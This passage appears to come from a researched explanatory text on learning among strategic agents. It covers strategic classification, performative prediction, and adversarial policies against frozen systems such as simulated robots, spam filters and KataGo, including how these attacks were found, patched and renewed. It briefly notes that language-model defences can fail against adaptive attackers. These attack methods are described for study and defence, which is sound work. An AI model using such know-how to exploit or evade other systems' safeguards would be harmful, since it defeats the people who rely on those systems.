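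A more serious limit is that all the players must consult the same oracle. When several sets of answers would be consistent, as in a game with several equilibria, the oracle selects one for all the players. It therefore provides some of the coordination that a theory of learning was supposed to explain. Real rivals share no such oracle, and each would have to approximate it separately.

### Agents that predict their own actions

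Standard theory treats an agent's policy as separate from the world it learns about. Meulemans and colleagues study *embedded* agents, which hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Such an agent predicts its own next action as well as its next observation. If other agents form beliefs about the agent, it needs a model of itself to predict what they will do.

To make these predictions consistent, Meulemans and colleagues introduce the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, an alternative to the reflective oracle. This idealised predictor can reason about universes containing agents that use it. They prove that it exists and that it gives embedded agents the grain of truth. The agents' play then approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best given its beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices.

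These correlations can make cooperation rational where ordinary game theory recommends defection. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability $c$. Its expected payoff is $3c$ if it cooperates and $c+5(1-c)$ if it defects, so it cooperates if $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two copies of one program will make the same choice if they face the same situation and do not randomise.

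This way of reasoning, called *evidential decision theory*, is controversial because an agent's choice does not cause a similar agent to choose the same way, even though it may be evidence of what that agent will do. Under *causal decision theory*, the more orthodox view, only the effects of a choice count, so an agent should defect even against a copy of itself.

Meulemans and colleagues reply that agents often are similar, because they share a base model or have found the same solution to a task. A learner that favours simple explanations also tends to expect similarity, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. But a rival can exploit this expectation by behaving like the learner until it is confident that she will match its choice, then defecting in a high-stakes round to earn 5 while the learner gets nothing. In a zero-sum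 game such as matching pennies, even real similarity gives the players no reason to cooperate.

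## Classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour in response

Many institutions, such as banks, schools and welfare offices, adopt a rule for deciding whom to accept. Applicants find out what the rule rewards and adjust to it. Their task is easier than that of a rival in matching pennies, who has to guess the learner's next move, because the rule is already in force. The designer can try to work out in advance how applicants will respond.

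A *classifier* is a program that assigns each case to a category, such as "accept" or "reject". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) mentions research showing that children from homes with more books do better at school. A school could use the number of books to select students, but parents who knew this could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

Economists described this problem long before machine learning became common. *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart for a remark he made in 1975, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 1976, Robert Lucas published what is now called the *Lucas critique*, which holds that patterns in past economic data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people's behaviour depended on the old policy. Neither statement includes a method for estimating the size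 of the effect or dealing with it.

### A published rule and a costly response

In the game that Hardt and colleagues define, the designer first publishes a classifier $f$, with $f(x)=1$ for acceptance and $f(x)=0$ for rejection. A person with true features $x$ can then display different features $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$. If acceptance is worth 1 to her, she displays

$$\Delta_f(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\left[f(x')-c(x,x')\right]$$

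Let $h(x)$ be 1 if she is really qualified and 0 if she is not. The designer wants the classifier that maximises

$$P\left(h(x)=f(\Delta_f(x))\right)$$

The designer commits to a classifier first and its subjects then best-respond, so the best classifier achieves the designer's Stackelberg value. Ordinary training instead maximises $P(h(x)=f(x))$, which is the right goal only if the subjects don't change their behaviour in response.

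### A cut-off that applicants can reach

Suppose there are 101 applicants, one at each score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and those with a true score of 0.6 or more are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and raising a score subtracts 5 per unit. Applicants within 0.2 of the cut-off raise their scores just enough to reach it, including those exactly 0.2 below, who break even.

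A cut-off of 0.6 classifies every applicant correctly before anybody reacts to it. Once the designer publishes it, the 20 people with true scores from 0.40 to 0.59 all raise their scores to 0.60, and the classifier wrongly accepts them, which is about 20% of all applicants.

If the designer retrains the classifier, applicants can adjust again. Suppose the designer later learns who was really qualified, and changes the cut-off only if another would make fewer errors on the displayed scores. The data now contain a cluster of 21 people at exactly 0.60, only one of whom is qualified. A cut-off of 0.61 would reject them all and make one mistake instead of 20, so the designer adopts it. Applicants then respond to the new cut-off, and the cluster moves to 0.61.

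| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted | Errors on the same data with a cut-off 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 19 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.69 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 11 |

Each increase puts the cut-off out of reach for one more unqualified person and adds one more qualified person to the cluster. After ten rounds of retraining, the cut-off is 0.70 and the cluster contains 10 unqualified people and 11 qualified ones. Rejecting the cluster would now add more errors than it removes, so retraining stops with about 10% of decisions wrong.

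A designer who anticipates the gaming sets the threshold at 0.80 from the start. Everyone with a true score of at least 0.60 can reach it and nobody else can, so every decision is correct.

This accuracy places a burden on qualified applicants. The 20 people with true scores from 0.60 to 0.79 must raise their scores to be accepted, even though they already qualify. Their average cost is about 0.53, and for the person at 0.60 the cost equals the full value of acceptance. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) measures this burden as the total cost to qualified people divided by the size of the whole population, which is about 0.10 here.

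The perfect result also depends on everybody being able to raise their score by the same amount. Suppose that half the people at each score can raise it by at most 0.1, while the other half can raise it by up to 0.3. A cut-off of 0.80 then wrongly rejects people in the first group with true scores from 0.60 to 0.69 and wrongly accepts people in the second with true scores from 0.50 to 0.59. About 10% of decisions are wrong, and no other cut-off produces fewer errors.

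### Classifiers with many features

With many features, the designer has to choose which ones to use and how to combine them. Hardt and colleagues solve this for what they call *separable* costs. In the simplest case, each set of features $x$ has a price $g(x)$, and moving from $x$ to $y$ costs the difference in price, or nothing if $y$ is cheaper:

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\,g(y)-g(x)\}$$

Two people whose features are equally hard to obtain, as measured by $g$, can reach any other set of features equally easily, so no classifier can accept one and reject the other. The designer therefore loses nothing by setting a cut-off on $g$, which means finding only one number from the data. This is easy to compute even when the true rule $h$ is very complicated. But if $g$ is only weakly related to who is qualified, even the best classifier will be inaccurate.

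*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, of any two people, at least one can imitate the other at no cost. If one student has more books and another has better test marks, one of them must be able to match the other on both at no cost. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get close to the best classifier, even if it is given the information about who is qualified.

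The designer may also not know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a learner that meets a series of people whose features and costs it doesn't know. The paper measures the learner's *Stackelberg regret*, a version of policy regret in which the learner chooses classifiers instead of actions.

### Stable models and optimal models

Performative prediction, introduced earlier with the routing app, drops the assumption that people pay costs to get a better result. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, assume only that deploying a model with parameters $\theta$ produces some distribution of data, $\mathcal D(\theta)$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a data point $z$, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

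$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model gives the same model back. In the example, every cut-off from 0.70 to 0.80 is stable, but the number of wrong decisions falls from 10 at 0.70 to none at 0.80, the only optimal cut-off. Retraining upwards from 0.60 stops at 0.70 because that is the first stable cut-off it reaches, even though it is the worst of them.

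*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Checking stability only requires retraining one model on the data it produced, whereas checking optimality requires finding out how people would respond to every other model. The paper adds that performative prediction covers more than Goodhart's law, because drivers who avoid a predicted jam change the traffic without trying to manipulate anything.

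An optimal model can also be bad for the people it judges. Suppose a bank has a safe group and a risky group of borrowers, of equal size, who would default 30% and 70% of the time if the bank treated them alike. It charges more to those it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default, and less to the others. For every percentage point by which its prediction for a group differs from 50%, that group's actual default rate moves 0.2 points further in the same direction. The formulas that Perdomo and colleagues derive for a biased coin then give:

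| Model | Predicted default rates | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 30% and 70% | 26% and 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 25% and 75% | 25% and 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 17% and 83% | 23% and 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated predictions. These are less accurate as probabilities, but they push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict, so the model's average error falls. The exaggeration also causes more people in the risky group to default.

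The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but they too helped cause the defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. The paper then discusses whether such predictors are valuable, since a predictor can pass every test of accuracy and still do harm through its influence.

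### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition with three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters change by a distance $d$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average, measured by how far one would have to shift the points of one distribution to produce the other.
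- The *smoothness* $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters.
- The *strong convexity* $\gamma$ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in the parameters.

Convergence requires

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

To see why, suppose two models differ by $d$. The data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is one half, ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to the stable model by a factor of about a thousand. Another result shows that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$, provided the loss does not change too fast with the data.

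In the cut-off example, raising the cut-off by 0.01 moves 20 displayed scores up by 0.01 and one down by 0.2. The average change is about 0.004 per person, so the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is moderate, at about 0.4. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the number of errors is neither smooth nor strongly convex in the cut-off. The number stays constant over gaps in the data and jumps elsewhere.

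Because of these flat stretches, retraining can undo a good cut-off. With the optimal cut-off of 0.80 in place, nobody displays a score between 0.60 and 0.79, so every cut-off from 0.60 to 0.80 fits the data perfectly. A program that broke the tie by choosing the lowest would return to 0.60 and wrongly accept 20 people again. If the designer set the cut-off slightly too high, at 0.81, retraining would return to 0.60 even without a tie, because the person with a true score of 0.60 could no longer reach the cut-off.

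Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. In one example, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts at least one half and always 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

They tested the theory in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people. Borrowers could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. Updating the model by one gradient step per round also converged when the responses were weak, even though none of the tested response strengths met the theoretical condition for that method. The theoretical conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least in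 this simulation, where the borrowers followed a simple formula.

### Several predictors and one population

Competing banks, navigation apps and investment funds often make predictions about the same people or prices. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study $n$ predictors whose forecasts all push the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to avoid a road. Predictor $i$ has influence $\lambda_i$, which might represent an investment fund's capital, and $L$ is the sum of these influences. Each predictor updates its model with an algorithm related to multiplicative weights, using learning rate $\eta$.

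In their simulation, each model divides a total weight of 1 between two features. If all predictors start with the same weight $p$ on the first feature, it changes by

$$p\leftarrow\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e^{\alpha(p-0.7)}},\qquad \alpha=20\eta(1+L)$$

The stable point is 0.7. Close to it, each round multiplies the remaining error by $1-0.21\alpha$, so the predictors settle only if $\alpha$ is below about 9.5. If each predictor has an influence of 1 and $\eta$ is 0.05, eight predictors settle but nine overcorrect for their combined effect. At a total influence of 14, the simulated weights and the prediction error both moved chaotically. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.01 would raise the limit to 46 predictors.

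Piliouras and Yu prove a version of both effects. Under some technical conditions, a given set of predictors reaches the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. But at any fixed learning rate, enough total influence makes the system chaotic, so small learning rates do not prevent chaos if new predictors keep joining. The proof of chaos assumes two features and a shared learning rate, and it guarantees erratic behaviour only from some starting points. In the model, predictions can change outcomes but not people's features, so it fits traffic and price forecasts better than applicants who game a test.

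### Evidence from Kenya and Colombia

The best field evidence on whether designers can anticipate gaming comes from an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Lenders there use data on people's phone habits to decide how much credit to offer, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their limits. To imitate such a system, the researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards based on it.

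The researchers first measured how hard it was for people to game different measures of their behaviour. Through an app, they offered randomly chosen participants money to change particular habits, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Participants found it easier to change what they sent than what they received, and easier to change texts than calls. Simple measures such as average call length were easier to manipulate than complex ones such as variation in call length.

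The researchers then trained two kinds of model to guess a person's characteristics, including income and intelligence, from phone use. One used standard methods, while the other used the measured costs to predict how people would respond to each possible rule and chose the rule that would work best after they responded. Participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, roughly 10 US dollars, if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some also received details of how the model made its decision.

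Revealing the rule reduced the standard models' predictive performance by 23% on average, but the other models' by only about 8%. Participants received rewards for imitating a type, not loans, so the stakes were lower than in real lending. Real borrowers might try harder and would have more time to learn from each other. In separate simulations, Björkegren and colleagues found that repeated retraining could perform badly and converge slowly or not at all.

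Their paper also recounts a study by Camacho and Conover (2011) of a real welfare programme in Colombia. After local officials learned how the programme's poverty score determined eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of families hiding their possessions, and even "borrowing and lending children". The stakes were much higher than in the Kenyan experiment, but the study measured money rather than the accuracy of a model. It also shows that a designer may have to consider the officials who record the data as well as the people the data describes.

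Merely asking people about something can change what they later report. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Banerjee and colleagues in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

### What a designer can still learn from data

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) examines whether classical learning guarantees still hold when deploying a classifier changes the data, and the designer has only data from before deployment. If people could respond in any way, learning is impossible. But if deployment changes the probability of each outcome by a known linear formula, any set of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable. The designer can use the formula to calculate from the old data how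 many errors each classifier would make after people react.

For example, suppose predicting a jam halves the chance that it happens, while predicting a clear road changes nothing. If a road has probability $p$ of being jammed, predicting a jam is wrong with probability $1-p/2$, and predicting a clear road is wrong with probability $p$. The best classifier therefore predicts a jam only when $p$ is above two thirds, rather than one half. Even then, its jam predictions are wrong at least half the time.

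Rodemann and colleagues derived error bounds that do not require the formula and applied them to German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. A job centre might predict who is likely to stay unemployed and offer those people training, which helps them find work and makes the prediction wrong. The bounds loosen as the centre assigns more people to training.

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance, say 90%, of including the right one. The guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask whether it can hold for a performatively stable model. They measure sensitivity by $L$ (unrelated to the total influence above), the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the model.

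If $L$ is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the coverage and a useful answer for every population with that sensitivity. It may have to list every possible answer, for instance that a borrower will either repay or default. If $L$ is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the amount of data required grows by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-L)^2}$$

That is four times as much data when $L$ is 0.5 and a hundred times as much when it is 0.9.

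In their lending example, $L$ is the effect of a loan on the probability of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' credit scores. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a loan changes the probability by 0.3, the bank needs about twice as much data. If the scores cluster so that the highest density is 4, $L$ is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Gaming causes this kind of crowding. In the cut-off example, moving the cut-off by 0.01 changes 21 of the 101 displayed scores. The $L$ used in conformal prediction depends on how many people move, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in the retraining theorem depends on how far they move, so $L$ is about 21 even though $\varepsilon$ is only 0.4. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, so a designer who knows they face this population can still do well.

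### When the response is a real improvement

Strategic classification usually assumes that people change only how qualified they appear, but some responses also make them more qualified, as when a student learns by studying for an exam. If applicants in the cut-off example raised their scores by becoming more qualified, a cut-off of 0.60 would produce no mistakes, because the 20 people just below it would all improve enough to deserve acceptance. A designer who expected faking and chose 0.80 would also make no mistakes, but that cut-off would be too high for those 20 people to reach, so they would not improve at all.

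So the same behaviour can require opposite policies, and neither displayed scores alone nor performative prediction shows which policy is right. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change and leaves out what people want. Stable and optimal models can therefore exist in both cases, but the theory does not establish whether people are better off.

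Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, suggest using knowledge of what causes the predicted outcome. In their example, an insurer predicts accident claims from a car's colour and its safety features. A driver who chooses another colour may get a lower premium without becoming safer, while one who installs safety features lowers both the premium and the risk. If the insurer uses only features that cause claims, drivers can lower their premiums only by changing something that affects the risk.

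This restriction discards useful information, since many good predictors are not causes. Kühne and colleagues show that the insurer can also keep some non-causal features if drivers' changes do not alter what those features indicate about the risk. For two common kinds of driver goals, the resulting predictions are at least as good as those based on causes alone. But the insurer must know which features cause which, or have data from several settings to help work this out.

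### When people do not respond exactly

Hardly anybody calculates the cheapest way past a classifier. Suppose that in the cut-off example only a share $s$ of the people who would gain from raising their scores actually do so, and that this share is the same for qualified and unqualified people. If the cut-off is $k$ steps of 0.01 above 0.60, with $k$ between 0 and 20, the expected number of wrong decisions is

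$$s(20-k)+(1-s)k$$

The first term counts unqualified people who get in, and the second counts qualified people who don't respond and are left out. If more than half of people respond, 0.80 is still the best cut-off. If fewer than half do, the best cut-off is 0.60, which ordinary training would have chosen. When exactly half respond, every cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80 makes 10 mistakes on average. Anticipating gaming that doesn't happen can therefore cause as many mistakes as ignoring gaming that does, and it wrongly excludes qualified people.

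Results on real data were more encouraging. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and simulated gaming that could be weaker or stronger than the method was designed for. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and its assumptions about how hard gaming would be were only roughly right. Hybrids of the two classifiers were often both accurate and resistant to gaming.

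People may also respond badly because they don't know the rule. Designers often keep classifiers secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that the details can leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies applicants who have to estimate a secret classifier from whatever data they can find. Their mistakes can harm the designer as well. Suppose the secret cut-off is 0.80, but a qualified applicant with a true score of 0.65 believes it is 0.75. She spends 0.5 to reach 0.75, and the classifier still rejects her.

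## Fixed policies facing rivals that keep training

Developers of many systems train a policy, test it and freeze it before deployment, partly because further training could introduce faults that nobody has tested for. A rival who can play against the frozen policy can keep training.

A rival that keeps training against a frozen policy avoids most of the difficulties described so far. The frozen policy is a fixed part of its environment, so the rival faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its old experience stays valid, and the convergence proof for Q-learning applies.

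### Average opponents and the worst opponent

Developers often judge a policy by its average result against a fixed set of opponents. A rival that trains against the policy is looking for the opponent that does best against it. *Exploitability* is how much a policy loses, relative to equilibrium, against that opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, let $v$ be the learner's equilibrium payoff and $u(\pi,\sigma)$ its average payoff when it plays policy $\pi$ against a rival's policy $\sigma$. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

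$$E(\pi)=v-\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

A rock-paper-scissors policy might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It breaks even against a uniform player, just as the equilibrium policy would. It loses half the rounds and wins a quarter against an opponent who always plays paper, so it loses 0.25 a round on average. No opponent can do better, and since $v$ is zero, the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

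A test can miss this. Suppose five of the ten test opponents always play scissors, three always play rock and two always play paper. The policy earns 0.25 a round against scissors, 0 against rock and −0.25 against paper, for an average of 0.075 across the ten opponents. It therefore looks better than the equilibrium policy, which earns zero against all ten.

The rival doesn't need to know the policy to find its weakness. After about 120 rounds of playing paper, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 0.25 at 95% confidence, which is just enough to show that paper is profitable. The inequality applies because the frozen policy draws each move independently from the same distribution.

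In large games, nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, because that would mean searching the whole game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates it by training a rival against the policy. The estimates converged to the true value in small games, but in large ones a trained rival gives only a lower bound, because training may have missed a better rival.

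### Spam filters as players in a game

In an early example, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows how the filter works. The filter used *naive Bayes*, which starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by a factor for each word, based on how common the word is in spam relative to legitimate mail.

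In one version of the experiment, the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for letting spam through, so the filter blocked a message only if the odds of spam were above 5.5 to 1. It would block a message with odds of 1,000 to 1, but if the spammer adds three harmless words that each divide the odds by ten, the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the message gets through.

Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to each message. Their collection held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer reacted and all 481 afterwards. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

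Ordinary changes in the mail did far less damage. A filter trained on one collection and tested on a different one did only slightly worse than a filter trained on the second collection.

The researchers then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message and adds up their probabilities. This filter missed only 93 spam messages when the spammer added words, and it blocked no legitimate mail. However, the researchers had designed it for exactly the spammer they simulated.

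When the spammer and the filter both kept adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. The spammer added words common in legitimate mail as camouflage. The next filter learned to associate those words with spam, so the spammer dropped them. By the following round of training, the words appeared mainly in legitimate mail again, which made them good camouflage once more.

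### Simulated robots that fall over

A rival can also change a policy's observations simply by the way it moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two-player games between simulated robots. The victims were neural networks that other researchers had trained for at least 680 million time steps by *self-play*, in which an agent practises against current or past copies of itself.

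Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its network weights. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. They called the result an *adversarial policy*, meaning one designed to make a particular opponent perform badly.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial one won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

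One possible explanation is that the runner had never met an opponent that behaved so strangely. But blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so strangeness alone was not enough. In another test, the researchers masked the runner's view of the blocker by replacing the blocker's position with a constant. The blockers' win rates were:

| Blocker | Runner can see it | Runner's view masked |
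|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Seeing the opponent helped the runner against an ordinary blocker but ruined its play against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore won by influencing what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it.

The attack was less effective in other games. In a sumo match, where a player that falls loses, the adversarial policy learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the policy won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the rival having fewer joint positions with which to confuse the victim, though a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over.

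Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new blocker trained against the improved runner then won at least as often as the first had. Like the first, it lay on the ground, but it won by tripping the runner.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

The robots were worse than humans at their tasks, so better players might not have such weaknesses. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

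Researchers trained rivals against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program. The rivals could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first rival won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training this rival took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rival created positions where KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules in use.

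Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from passing too early, and the rival lost all 1,000 of its next games. But a new rival trained against the patched version found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The new rival also beat KataGo without the patch:

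| KataGo's search per move | Games | Rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but at 10 million visits each move takes over an hour, even on a powerful home computer.

The rival loses to amateurs at Go but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single ranking by strength can represent them.

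Humans can copy the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from records of the rival's games and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, according to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a top human player beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

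Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings like those in the attack. By May 2023, the original rival won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their rival further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

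Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they built a program around a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network. KataGo's own type processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. For each defence, they trained new rivals:

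| Defended program | Its search per move | New rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The rival that won 91% of games used a new trick. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. All the other rivals in the table won by capturing rings of stones, though the rings had different shapes.

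In a comment on the post *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer doubted that the differences between the ring attacks mean much. If he is right, the programs have fewer separate weaknesses than there are successful attacks. It would also mean that training aimed at one known weakness failed to remove it, although people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap.

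The defences did make attacks harder. The rival that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and more training did not help. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. No published test appears to show whether newly trained rivals can still beat the current version. KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), experts had not expected him to win, and he took the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

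A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs with deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit the earlier findings but are not a test of a current network.

### Testing against known rivals and new ones

After nine rounds of training, Tseng and colleagues' final defender lost only a few percent of its games against the eight earlier attackers it had trained to resist, so it would have scored excellently on a benchmark made up of those attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

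A score on a fixed test set doesn't show how well a policy will do against a rival that adapts. Even a very large test only estimates the policy's average result against opponents from the same source. If one strategy in a million beats the policy, a test against 1,000 randomly chosen strategies has about a 0.1% chance of including one that does. An adapting rival doesn't choose at random, because it learns from each game which changes bring it closer to winning. Similarly, a language model's defences can stop every attack in a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker who adapts to them.

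Practice partners can be equally misleading when agents share a goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a frozen policy in a cooking game where both players earn the same reward. The policy scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. It relied on the two cooks always moving around each other clockwise, so a partner that moved differently blocked its way. The training method was designed to keep the partner from lowering the score through simple sabotage, such as refusing to cook.

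A more informative test freezes the policy, trains a rival against it, and reports how much access and computing power the rival had. Developers have to repeat the test after each repair, because stopping one attack is little evidence that the policy can stop the next. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Three of the attackers in the nine-round experiment did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers' training had got stuck, because the final attacker beat all of the defenders, including the three that the earlier attackers had struggled against.

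### How much access and computing power an attack needs

One reply to these results is that real attackers rarely have such good access. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and instead studied how an attacker can learn enough about a classifier to get past it. The attackers of the robots and KataGo knew less than the spammer but could still practise against the exact policy they wanted to beat. The owner of a private system can limit how often outsiders use it and watch for suspicious behaviour.

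Some experiments give the attacker powers that no ordinary rival would have. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary greatly weakened players of small poker games by removing some of their available actions, which an opponent at a poker table can't do. This shows that the players depended heavily on a few decisions.

Attackers can partly get around limited access by practising on a different system. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that attacks can carry over from one victim to another. The rival that Wang and colleagues trained only on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. Human experts did far better with the attack because they could understand the idea behind it and adapt it. Keeping a policy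 private therefore protects it only weakly if it shares faults with a public one.

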